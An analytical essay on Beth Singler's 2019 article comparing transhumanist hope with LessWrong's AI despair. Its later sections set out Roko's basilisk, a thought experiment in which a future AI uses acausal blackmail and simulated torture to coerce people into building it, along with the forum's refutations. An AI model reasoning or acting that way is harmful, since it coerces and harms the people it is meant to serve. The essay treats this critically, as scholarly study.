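# Beth Singler's "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism" (2019)

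## The article, its background and its method

Beth Singler's *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) is an anthropological article about people who expect artificial intelligence to transform human life or to end it. *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published it in March 2019 (volume 54, number 1, pages 156–176). Singler compares the people at a British conference on transhumanism, her example of hope, with the members of the online forum LessWrong, her example of despair. Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits. LessWrong's members try to reason better and often discuss the dangers of AI. Singler argues that both groups follow the pattern of religious eschatology, which is teaching about the end of the world and the final fate of humanity, and she finds anxiety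 beneath both the hope and the despair.

Singler is a digital and cultural anthropologist who trained in theology and religious studies at Cambridge and has taught at the University of Zurich since 2022. Before she turned to AI, she studied groups on the edge of religion. Her doctoral thesis was about the Indigo Children, whom some New Age believers take to be a new, spiritually gifted kind of child, and she had also written about people who entered "Jedi" as their religion on the British census. Scholars in that field debate whether the word "religion" fits such groups, and she asks the same question about transhumanists and AI forums, most of whose members are atheists.

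### A lecture in Bedford

The article began as a keynote lecture that Singler gave on 6 April 2018 at CenSAMM's *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalypse* in Bedford, England. She was also the conference's adviser. The lecture was titled "Mind in the Wrong Place", and in its abstract she proposed that AI disturbs people because they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. In the article she calls this idea "mind out of place" and uses it to explain the reaction on LessWrong.

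*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) traces the Centre for the Critical Study of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CenSAMM) to a religious group in Bedford. In 1919 Mabel Barltrop, who lived in the town, declared herself the daughter of God. Her followers, mostly wealthy single women and widows, formed the Panacea Society and bought houses near her, in what they believed was the original Garden of Eden. They were millenarians, people who await an age of perfection on earth. The last of them died in 2012, and the society's considerable property and money passed to a charitable trust, which set up CenSAMM in 2015 and later paid for the conference. CenSAMM itself has no religious alignment.

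*Zygon* published Singler's article together with three other papers from the conference. One is about chatbots and prayer, another is about uploading minds into computers, and the third is about race. In the third, Syed Mustafa Ali criticizes Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion on whom Singler relies most.

### Apocalypse and Apocalyptic AI

A cheerful conference can be apocalyptic in the older sense of the word, which includes hope as well as catastrophe. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation" or "disclosure", which opens the last book of the New Testament. Scholars use the English word for a kind of text in which a heavenly source discloses hidden things to a human being. According to the centre's *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM), such texts may foretell the judgement of the wicked, and also salvation and a transformed world.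 This was good news for readers who counted themselves among the righteous. The sense of plain catastrophe came later; the *Oxford English Dictionary* has an early example from 1894. Singler keeps the older sense, using "apocalypticism" for the expectation that the present order will soon end and that something else will replace it, for better or worse. She adds that the better outcome often awaits only a select minority, whom the speakers themselves define.

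Singler takes her model of how people apply such expectations to machines from Geraci, who gave the conference's other keynote. He coined the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a belief he found in popular science books, above all those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both predicted that machines would soon far surpass human intelligence and that people would then copy their minds into computers and live for ever. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compares these predictions with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and finds the same structure in both. The comparison below uses the four elements that he and Robinson list.

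| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with their bodies |
| A new world | God sets up a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines create a world of pure computation |
| Transformed beings | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds and become immortal software |

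The elements are connected. Moravec and Kurzweil value the mind and regard the body as a hindrance to it, so they see bodily life as a kind of exile that uploading ends. (In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) Geraci had listed only three elements, without the dualism.) Moravec and Kurzweil also share the ancient writers' certainty about the outcome, though they attribute the course of history to evolution and the exponential growth of computing power rather than to God. Singler adopts this point directly, saying that AI, evolution or technological determinism can take the place of a god in the older story.

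Geraci also argues that in Japan, by contrast, Shinto and Buddhist ideas let people treat robots as partners and even as participants in sacred life. Factories there once brought in Shinto priests to perform rites for new industrial robots. This matters for Singler's method because, if Geraci is right, the technology alone does not determine whether people read it apocalyptically, and anyone studying fears of AI has to look at the culture in which they arise.

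Geraci's scheme fits Singler's hopeful case better than her despairing one. All four of its elements lead up to a rescue, but someone who expects a machine to enslave or torment humanity expects no glorious new world. Despair has a closer precedent in the judgement and destruction of the wicked in the old texts. CDAMM includes this among the features of the genre, but Geraci does not list it as a separate element.

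### The anthropology of anxiety

Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". The researcher pays attention to incidents of fear and describes which patterns repeat, how they change from place to place, and which stories dominate. The researcher then explains the incidents through their cultural setting, using what anthropologists know about other settings. For AI, that setting includes films and novels as well as news of real machines.

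Singler builds her approach from the history of psychology and medicine, starting with Sigmund Freud. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud named three sources of human suffering: the body, which decays; the external world, which can destroy us; and our relations with other people. Singler finds a counterpart for each in talk about AI. Transhumanists feel trapped in decaying bodies. People who fear losing control of AI see it as an overwhelming external force. Those who imagine a sentient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks, worry about their relations with another being. She offers this as a possible reading, without committing herself to Freud's theory. It gives her a way to sort AI anxieties by what they are about, and a first reason to group people who long for uploading with people who dread extinction. It does not show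 that Freud's mechanism is at work in either group.

Freud also wrote about the uncanny, the eeriness of dolls and waxworks. Singler connects this idea to the roboticist Masahiro Mori's "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human, and then to anthropological work on things that fit no settled category. She bases her account of LessWrong on this anthropological work.

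The American surgeon George W. Crile, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, held that fear is the memory of pain. An animal that has been hurt fears the thing that hurt it, and this helps it survive. This account alone cannot explain fear of a superintelligence, because no such machine has ever hurt anyone. Singler therefore adds a later idea from the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer and colleagues, who trace the modern view of anxiety as "the capacity to imagine pain and not merely to recollect pain" to Crile and Freud together. This lets her argue that people who fear something that has never happened get their picture of it from the stories their culture provides.

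Kirmayer and colleagues, in their 1995 survey of anxiety disorders, also supply evidence that culture shapes fear itself. They discuss *taijin kyofusho*, a fear of interacting with other people that Japanese clinicians recognise as a distinct disorder, and they warn that doctors can mistake ritual purification for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Singler adds a case from a study of the Druze, a religious community of the Middle East whose members believe in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may explain that he drowned in an earlier life. An observer unaware of reincarnation could describe the phobia but would miss what it means to the child. Singler compares the Druze, who look for marks of a past life in the present, with people who have apocalyptic expectations of AI and look in the present for signs of what is coming.

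The parallel is suggestive but imperfect, because Kirmayer and colleagues wrote about disorders that bring people to a doctor, while Singler writes about the mood of conference talks and forum threads. She infers anxiety from what people said and posted, which is normal in ethnography but is weaker evidence of what any one person felt than a clinical interview or questionnaire would be.

### Existential hope and existential despair

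Singler uses "existential" in the title to refer to existence, as in "existential risk", a danger to the survival of the whole species. The word is only loosely connected to Existentialism, the philosophical movement. She uses "existential hope" for the expectation that technology will let humanity flourish, even if it changes what humans are, and "existential despair" for the expectation that it will leave humanity inferior, dominated or extinct. She applies both terms to personal expressions of feeling as well as to forecasts about the species.

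Singler treats hope, too, as a form of anxiety, arguing that people who long for a transformed future are unhappy with the present. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If gloomy and cheerful talk both count as signs of anxiety, neither can be evidence against the thesis, so its support depends largely on whether the hopeful group shows some independent sign of distress. Singler points to the urgency with which one speaker at the conference called for an end to suffering.

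The phrase "existential hope" was already in use with a different meaning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) introduced it in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Singler's reference list does not include the report. The report's definitions rest on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An "existential eucatastrophe" (from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale) is an event after which expected value is much higher. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

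Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a free future is worth 100 and an unfree one is worth 0. If the chance of freedom is 90 per cent, the expected value is 90. When the regime takes over, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected value to 1, which is a catastrophe even though humanity has not gone extinct. If humanity then escapes and regains its old prospects, the expected value returns to 90, which is a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a real eucatastrophe.

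Existential hope in the Oxford report is a probability that doesn't depend on how anyone feels, whereas in Singler's article it is an outlook that an ethnographer can observe and that can be strong even when the real chances are poor. The same people can therefore be classed differently under the two senses. The LessWrong announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with close ties to the forum, as working to reduce existential risk and, if it aims to build a safe AI, as also seeking to increase existential hope. Singler uses the forum as her example of despair. Both descriptions can be true, since people may work for a good outcome out of fear of a bad one.

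### Sources and procedure

Singler's main method was participant observation, in which the researcher joins in an activity while studying it. She attended both days of the conference, listened to the panels and took part in group discussions. She also joined a session for people who knew nothing of the organisers' aims, taking the role of a newcomer although she had studied such ideas before. The conference took place in 2016, during the Go match in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

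Online she mostly "lurked", meaning that she read without posting. This avoided disturbing the conversation, but she could not ask anyone what they meant or whether they were joking. Her second case centres on a 2010 exchange about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it. Her study of this exchange was closer to archival reading than to fieldwork, because she had to work from what survived. Her article cites copies of the original post, which she found hard to access, and a screenshot of the reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

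Singler also uses Twitter posts and a survey. The posts show how people outside the forum reacted to news about AI. Some respond to a robot video from October 2018, so she gathered those after the Bedford lecture. The LessWrong community ran the survey in 2016, and its roughly three thousand responses show members' age, sex, race and religious views.

This kind of material can show that people repeat the same film references, the same religious analogies, and the same move from a forecast to a demand for action. It cannot show how common a belief is, because Singler chose the tweets as illustrations rather than sampling them, the people at one conference do not represent all transhumanists, and she uses the survey to describe who the members are, not how many of them felt despair. It also cannot settle whether any forecast is true, which Singler does not try to do. She thinks that focusing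 on whether prophecies come true misses the moral and social commentary in them. Geraci similarly calls the promises of Apocalyptic AI important "whether or not they are plausible". A likeness to the Book of Revelation does not make a forecast false, and judging whether a superintelligence will arrive, or how it would behave, requires another sort of evidence.

To limit harm to the people she studied, Singler withheld the names of the conference speakers, the society that organised the event and the place where it met. The event was only partly public, because the society controlled who heard of it and who could buy tickets. She also anonymised online contributors, except Yudkowsky, who speaks and publishes widely on AI under his own name. The precaution is reasonable, but it means nobody else can go back to the society and check her description of it.

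Singler discloses that her research was part of "Human Identity in the Age of Nearly Human Machines", a project that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge from February 2016 to September 2018. She also discloses that she was an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. That centre shares premises and resources with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose definition of existential risk she quotes in the article.

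## Existential hope: the transhumanist conference

Singler's example of hope is a two-day conference that a student-founded philosophical society held in March 2016. The society had international members and 681 people in its Facebook group, though Singler saw about 60 active members there. On the first day of the conference she counted four men to every woman, and the ratio was about the same on the second, when 50 to 60 people came. Most attendees were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. The organisers and main speakers were also white men, mainly from Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Britain. Two women spoke on panels and one chaired a session.

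The society had hired an oak-panelled room at an old British university, hung with portraits of eminent men. Tea came from a kettle on the floor, near the only socket. Panels of four sat behind a long table, as at any humanities conference. Singler describes no ceremony or worship, so the likeness to religion has to come from what people said.

The society wanted to find, by rational enquiry alone, a metaethical rule (a principle about what makes anything good or right) that could guide every other ethical decision. Its founder opened by asking "What is the good?" and then what people should do with NBIC technology (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science), which transhumanists expect to converge. AI belongs to this group. One speaker was pleased that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had won him a bet with another academic about when a program would manage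 such a win, whereas many people online reacted to the victory with fear.

### E's argument

A speaker whom Singler calls E, the leader of a transhumanist organisation outside the society, answered the founder's question by claiming that there is "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient ...". He acknowledged that the aim is old, citing Buddhism, but thought the means were new. He said that natural selection, a "messy" process, had left people discontented and greedy, and that technology might now undo these effects. It could reduce pain and raise the hedonic set point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. People would then be happier from birth, which E said would "maximize the good".

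The fact that discontent evolved does not show that people can safely do without it. Crile thought that fear helps animals survive, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. E would need to show that something else could provide that protection. He also treated ending suffering and maximizing the good as one goal, but making a contented person happier serves only the second.

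The audience was more worried about free will. Some cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a state keeps the lower castes content with a drug called soma. Everyone agreed that Huxley's world was a dystopia, but E denied that his own proposal led there. He said that low mood goes with subordination and defeat, so happier citizens would be more active and the balance of power in society would change. He argued that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas people with a higher set point would respond to a wider range of stimuli and want to explore.

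E's reply answers the charge that happiness makes people docile, if he is right about the psychology. He may have cause and effect reversed, since defeat can lower a person's mood, and lifting the mood would not undo the defeat. His reply does not settle the question about freedom, because someone whose parents or government fixed their temperament before birth did not choose it, however energetic they are.

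The discussion then moved from happier humans to what participants called posthumans, descendants whom technology has altered so much that the word "human" may no longer fit. Participants reasoned that if nobody suffered or died, humanity would have to leave Earth. They described the planet as disposable and did not address what overpopulation would do to it in the meantime. Singler takes the whole vision as her case of existential hope because the participants saw it as progress for all humanity.

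### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Singler compares this hope with the early Christian hope that Geraci describes, in which God intervenes in history for the last time and gives the righteous a perfect world and glorified bodies. The conference matches some parts of the Christian hope much better than others.

The early Christians and E both condemned the present world for its suffering, but they disagreed about the cause. The Christians blamed oppressors, whom they believed God would punish. E blamed natural selection, which has no intentions and cannot be guilty, so his story has no wicked people and no day of judgement.

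The match is loosest on the intervention itself. Singler calls the NBIC convergence the "secular intervention into history" that transhumanists hope for, but these technologies come out of ordinary research, whereas God enters history from outside. By Singler's own description, posthumans would emerge through long-term adoption of cyborg technology, which joins machines to living bodies, so the change would be gradual rather than sudden. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, regards the method as the main difference between transhumanism and traditional religion, since transhumanists turn to technology rather than to prayer, ritual and moral discipline.

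The closest parallel is that both groups hoped for perfected bodies, free of pain and death. But the hope expressed at the conference did not include resurrection, so only those alive when the technology arrives would benefit. E did not reserve the benefits for the righteous either, as his concern extended to all sentient beings. This fits poorly with Singler's remark that apocalyptic hope often awaits only a select minority, though the cost of the technology might produce such a minority in practice.

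Leaving a used-up Earth for a new world resembles the passing away of the old order in the Book of Revelation. But posthumans would settle other parts of the same universe, while in Revelation the new Jerusalem comes down from heaven to a renewed earth. Singler concedes in a note that not all transhumanists think Earth is disposable. Some argue that humanity has treated it that way and must now leave to survive. Their version is closer to religious prophecy than the one she heard at the conference, because it traces the coming disaster to human wrongdoing.

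The biggest element missing from E's account is God, who in the old texts judges people and guarantees the outcome. Singler's suggestion that evolution can stand in for God fits Kurzweil but not E, who treated evolution as the source of the trouble. AI does not take God's place either, because it was only one of several technologies under discussion and E's remedy was a change in human mood. Nothing in his account guaranteed the better future, which helps explain why he pressed his listeners to bring it about.

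### Anxiety, prophecy and the call to act

E told his audience that ending suffering was urgent and that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Singler describes his listeners as mainly early-career academics, who usually produce articles that seldom change anything in public life. She reads this urgency as anxiety about the present.

Singler finds the same anxiety in a prediction by Kurzweil that the news site Inverse reported in 2017. Once people upload their brains to the cloud, he said, they will need less brain space for information, and "we're going to be funnier, we're going to be better at music". He added that they will be sexier and will show more fully everything people value in humans. She thinks such predictions must reflect what the speaker finds lacking in people today.

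The inference is stronger for E, who named a present evil and called it urgent, than for Kurzweil, who described an improvement. A person can want to play the piano better without being distressed at playing it badly. Even E's urgency may have been a moral conclusion rather than dread, because anyone who believes that suffering is bad and that technology could end it has a reason to hurry.

Singler argues that a prophecy is often a moral commentary joined to a call to act, so that people can prevent or ensure the future it describes. This account does not depend on anyone's feelings. In the Bible, for example, Jonah warns Nineveh that it will fall, the people repent, and God spares the city. His warning failed as a forecast, but it changed how people behaved. E's talk can be read in the same way, as a criticism of greedy and discontented humanity that ends with an instruction. Singler concludes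 that scholars should study AI apocalypticism as action and even ritual, as well as a set of stories.

Not all transhumanist prediction includes a call to act. The Singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin rapidly improving themselves. James Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, says most people who await it think it will come whatever people do, much as most religious millennialists think of the end times. If prophecy requires a call to act, E is more of a prophet than Kurzweil, who is more of an apocalypticist. Singler's definition of prophecy is also broad enough to include a campaigner against smoking or air pollution, who describes a bad future, blames present conduct and tells people to change it. Few would call that prophecy. To separate E from the campaigner, Singler has to rely on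 the vision of immortal bodies among the stars.

### Is transhumanism a religion?

In the session for newcomers, Singler suggested to the participants that their search for the ultimate ground of the good sounded like religious talk of a deity on whom existence and morality rest. They strongly denied it. She still holds that transhumanist groups draw on religious language and framings, "perhaps unconsciously".

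They denied that their ethics resembled belief in God. Singler does not report asking them whether their picture of the future resembled an apocalypse, so their answer bears only indirectly on her main thesis. They also had a fair point, because philosophers have looked for a basis for the good since Plato, many of them without religion.

Anthropologists distinguish the terms people use to describe themselves from the terms a scholar uses to compare them with others. A linguist can correctly describe a rule of grammar that speakers follow but say they have never heard of. Likewise, "apocalyptic" may fit people who dislike the word. Their denial matters more if the scholar makes a claim about what they mean or where they got their ideas, but even then it doesn't settle the question, since people inherit ideas without knowing the source.

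Singler writes that the conference's hopes are "patterned after" religious apocalypses. This is a claim about origins, and likeness alone cannot establish it. The wish to escape death and deprivation is very widespread, so two groups could easily arrive at such hopes separately. Hughes finds the search for immortality in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, and he cites a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war where people live to 80,000. A record of what the speakers had read would be better evidence of borrowing, as would a detail too peculiar for both groups to have invented.

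There is some evidence of this kind for the movement as a whole. The biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, gave transhumanism its name in a 1957 essay, and Tirosh-Samuelson notes that thirty years earlier he had published a treatise called *Religion without Revelation*. Campa (2026) recounts in *Transumanesimo e religioni* that in 1959 Huxley wrote the preface to the English edition of a book by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that evolution was leading humanity towards spiritual union. Hughes traces a longer descent, from religious millennialism through Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment. In a dissertation, Sherbert (2024) goes further and calls transhumanism a "survival of Christian religious ideology" presented as science. None of this shows how the ideas reached E or the students. The only religious source Singler records E citing is Buddhism, and he cited it on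 ending suffering, which is not an apocalyptic idea.

Whether transhumanism is a religion depends on the definition of religion. Tirosh-Samuelson concludes that it functions as one, with authoritative texts and leaders, an ethics, and a vision of where history is going. But she calls the work on enhancing people in the present straightforwardly secular, and traces it partly to utilitarianism. She considers the hope of immortality in cyberspace apocalyptic. E's plan to raise people's mood belongs mostly with the secular work. The talk of posthumans leaving Earth is closer to the apocalyptic hope, and is the part of the conference that best supports Singler's argument.

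In *Transcending the Animal*, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins (2005) agrees that religion and transhumanism both grow out of a refusal to accept that a human being is only a clever, mortal animal, but he denies that transhumanism is a religion. He argues that passionate or religious vocabulary proves little, since people also speak of the high priests of rock and roll. He adds that transhumanism offers no ultimate purpose, and that a posthuman with nothing to live for could still be bored. The World Transhumanist Association, then the movement's main international body, gave a similar reason for saying that it was not a religion. By this test, the student society was closer to religion than the wider movement was, because it was looking for an ultimate rule of the good, though it did so by argument, as secular philosophers do.

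Transhumanists are divided over religion. Hughes reports that in a 2007 survey of the association's members, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise nontheist, but a third described themselves as in some way religious or spiritual, including 8 per cent who were Christian. The Mormon Transhumanist Association openly compares the Singularity with the Millennium of Mormon teaching. Kurzweil has also acknowledged the resemblance, with a joke picture of himself as a street prophet of the end times. The survey figures come from the movement's early years, and Campa knows of no recent survey on a comparable scale.

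Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, object that scholars on both sides have studied doctrines and functions but neglected what transhumanists experience. Following the psychologist William James, they look for brief, overwhelming states that people cannot put into words but that seem to reveal a truth. They find something like this among Mormon transhumanists, including a mother who recalled her love for the hospital machines that had kept her and her son alive. Singler reports no such experience from the conference, where people argued about what technology ought to do.

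## Existential despair: LessWrong and Roko's basilisk

Singler found her example of despair online, where expressions of fear about AI tend to follow three patterns. People post short, frightened comments about the future, borrow from science fiction, and often add new or adapted memes. She illustrates these patterns with Twitter replies to a video that the company Boston Dynamics released on 11 October 2018, in which its humanoid robot Atlas jumped over obstacles and onto high platforms. One person wrote "Kill it now". Others mentioned Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another joked that a man who had attacked a Boston Dynamics robot with a hockey stick in an earlier video should enter witness protection.

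AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had drawn similar comments in 2016. One person watched a whole game to see how smart the program was and concluded, "NOW I'm scared". Singler acknowledges that many of these posts are jokes. A joke about killer robots may express real unease or just a fondness for films about them.

Singler found a fourth element, philosophical argument, on LessWrong. Members value careful reasoning and write long posts that draw longer comment threads, so their fears do not look much like those in the tweets. Singler still argues that the same anxiety is present, citing Roko's basilisk as evidence.

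### The argument

A LessWrong member called Roko posted the thought experiment on 23 July 2010. It is hard to understand without some ideas that members were already discussing, especially those from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational.

The LessWrong wiki article *Roko's basilisk* starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does ($15 rather than $10, or $1 rather than nothing). Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, therefore recommends defecting, and two players who follow it get $1 each. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are $10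 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks wiser. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that recommends cooperating in this case. Under this theory, an agent should take account of others whose reasoning mirrors its own, even if they have no causal contact with it and live at different times.

Roko noticed that the same reasoning might allow threats. In the wiki's version, Alice lives before Bob and knows exactly how Bob's program works. Bob will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. Alice can work this out before Bob exists, so she pays. This is "acausal" blackmail, because nothing Bob does causes her to pay. Roko put a future AI in Bob's place and present-day people in Alice's.

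His AI was not a malicious one. It was the kind Yudkowsky hoped for, whose goal would be humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought better. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Such an AI will exist one day, and it will accept harm to a few people if many more benefit.
2. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them would want to have existed sooner.
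3. People who knew this and kept some of their money might have given more if they had expected punishment.
4. The AI can punish even the dead, by simulating them, and people should care about their simulations as they care about themselves.
5. People today and the AI can predict each other well enough for its future decision to affect theirs.
6. The AI commits itself to the punishment and carries it out when the time comes.

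The AI gains nothing by threatening people who have never heard the argument, because they cannot respond to the threat. Understanding the argument makes someone able to respond and therefore a target, which is why merely reading the post seemed dangerous. A commenter compared it to the "basilisk" in David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), an image that harms anyone who looks at it. Singler explains the name only through the mythical animal, but Langford's story suits her case better, because the comparison shows LessWrong members borrowing from science fiction as the Twitter users did.

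Most readers on LessWrong rejected the argument. They objected mainly to the last premise, because once the AI exists, torture uses up resources and cannot change the past. A defender can reply that a timeless decision theorist might keep its commitments anyway, but this requires the AI and the human to predict each other very accurately. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough about such an AI to get themselves blackmailed, even on purpose. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out, and no human could check whether it would. People who make a policy of ignoring such threats also give the AI no reason to make them. This last point is strongly expected to hold, but the wiki concedes that nobody has formally proved that these decision theories resist blackmail.

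Yudkowsky also disputed the first premise, since an AI that tortured people would have failed to represent human values. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article from a site critical of LessWrong, adds that a chain of uncertain premises is much less likely to be true than any one of them. Even if each of the six had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, which is generous for most of them, the chance of all six being true would be under 2 per cent.

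### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in a comment that called him an idiot and told readers not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive. Within four hours of Roko's post, he had deleted it and the whole discussion. In a second comment, the one Singler quotes, he banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

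Some evidence supports this. Roko mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had had terrible nightmares about the idea. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across transhumanism or the Singularity. RationalWiki's editors say that distressed readers emailed them for help because LessWrong would not discuss the subject. Only Roko's regret is first-hand and the rest is hearsay, but together these accounts make it hard to doubt that a few people suffered.

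The ban is much weaker evidence of what LessWrong's members believed. In 2014 Yudkowsky said that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that someone might repair the argument, and he saw no benefit in spreading it. His 2010 comment mostly supports this account, since in it he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so he took the post at least somewhat seriously.

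The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the basilisk famous. It also hid the refutations, so readers who were already frightened could no longer find the comments that might have calmed them. The moderation may therefore have prolonged some of the distress that Singler describes.

### What Roko wanted

In Singler's retelling, the AI "would necessarily have to punish" anyone who had not worked towards its creation, perhaps with eternal torment, and the threat gives people a motive to build it. Roko called the punishment only an "ominous possibility", and limited it to people who knew about existential risk and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. In his scenario, the AI might make life hell for the less generous half of those already helping, while people who had ignored the problem enjoyed a world of plenty. Singler notes that the danger falls on those who have heard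 of the AI, but she leaves out that it might punish its own supporters.

The larger difference is over what Roko wanted people to do. According to Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko was arguing against building an AI with this goal. When a commenter said such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

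Bensinger's correction oversimplifies slightly, because Roko's post also offered individuals a way to appease the AI. Roko accepted the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Anyone who bought a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to donate the winnings, would therefore win and donate in some branch, and this might satisfy the AI. When asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". His post still contains a call to action, as Singler's account of prophecy requires. But he called for a change to the AI's design, whereas she says the forum's members could choose to work on creating the being that threatens them.

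### Pascal's wager and implicit religion

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people unsure whether God exists should live as believers, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. Some forum members immediately saw the basilisk's likeness to this argument, which Singler had examined in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). In that paper, she treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in activities that people regard as secular. In the conference abstract that preceded it, *Don't read this post* (2016), she asks how a community that defines itself by its rationality draws a moral boundary between itself and religion, and declines to debate the logic of the basilisk argument.

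Members noticed the pattern too. Some said they had first heard of the basilisk in Sunday school. A respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called it a "Rational Devil" and the superintelligent AI a "Rational Messiah". Singler makes the AI sound more like a deity by calling it "the Singularity". On LessWrong that word meant the event, and Roko called the AI a "singleton".

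The wager and the basilisk share the weakness of considering only one possible being. Pascal left out the possibility of a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's, and in 2020 Roko accepted both this objection and the comparison with Pascal. But the gambler's choice doesn't affect whether Pascal's God exists, while people could prevent the basilisk from existing by refusing to build it.

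A closer religious precedent is Jesus's saying in the Gospel of Luke that a servant who knew his master's will and did not act on it will receive more blows than one who did not know it. The basilisk shares the unusual idea that knowledge makes a person liable. On this point LessWrong is much closer to the old apocalypses than the conference speaker E, who described a future with no judge. Its members' family backgrounds may also have exposed them to the idea. In the 2016 survey, 84.2 per cent of those who answered held no religious views, but only 29.9 per cent came from families without religion. Still, Roko could have reached the idea without the Bible, because it follows from his premises about incentives.

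### Mind out of place

Singler begins explaining the fear with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are on the dinner table. Douglas argued that people feel disgust or fear at whatever violates their categories and surround it with taboos. Singler applies the same idea to the unexpected minds that people perceive in AI, which she calls "mind out of place".

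Singler connects the basilisk to liminality. Arnold van Gennep used the term for the middle stage of a ritual, when an initiate has left one status but not yet entered another, and Victor Turner developed it. Scholars now also apply it to beings that straddle categories, such as the centaur, part human and part animal, or the ghost, neither alive nor properly dead. The basilisk straddles past, present and future, because it influences people now although it does not exist now. She also draws on the philosopher Julia Kristeva's "abject", which is whatever "disturbs identity, system, order". She stresses that liminality is a passing state rather than a fixed category. AI keeps changing, so people cannot settle what it is.

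This explanation works quite well for the uneasy viewer of a Go match, who had assumed that only humans could play like that. It works less well for LessWrong, whose members had been discussing artificial minds for years and were unlikely to be surprised by one. A misplaced mind also doesn't always frighten people, since a speaker at the transhumanist conference was delighted by the same match. The basilisk frightened people because it threatened torture. A future AI that rewarded its supporters would be just as liminal, but presumably nobody would have had nightmares about it.

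Douglas's theory may explain the ban better than it explains the fear, because a community that forbids even mentioning something is behaving much as she would predict. But Yudkowsky had a practical reason for the ban, like a laboratory that keeps a dangerous recipe secret, and that kind of secrecy is not a taboo.

### Indulgences and tithes

After the basilisk became known, critics accused its promoters of using it to raise money for AI research. Fear of punishment could lead people to donate to MIRI, and Singler says that some might compare these donations with the indulgences that pardoners once sold to Christians who hoped to shorten their punishment for sin. The threats are similar, but pardoners advertised, whereas Yudkowsky, who worked at MIRI, deleted the post about the basilisk. Bensinger observes that the sites repeating the charge never cite anyone who used the argument to ask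 for money.

Her second comparison concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others most with the resources available. Its membership overlaps with LessWrong's. Some members pledge at least ten per cent of their income, for life or until retirement, to whichever organisations can use it best. Singler calls this a form of secular tithing that begins with a verbal ritual. The pledge is not legally binding, but those who take it can report their giving each year, and the movement mentions the benefits of peer pressure in its own materials.

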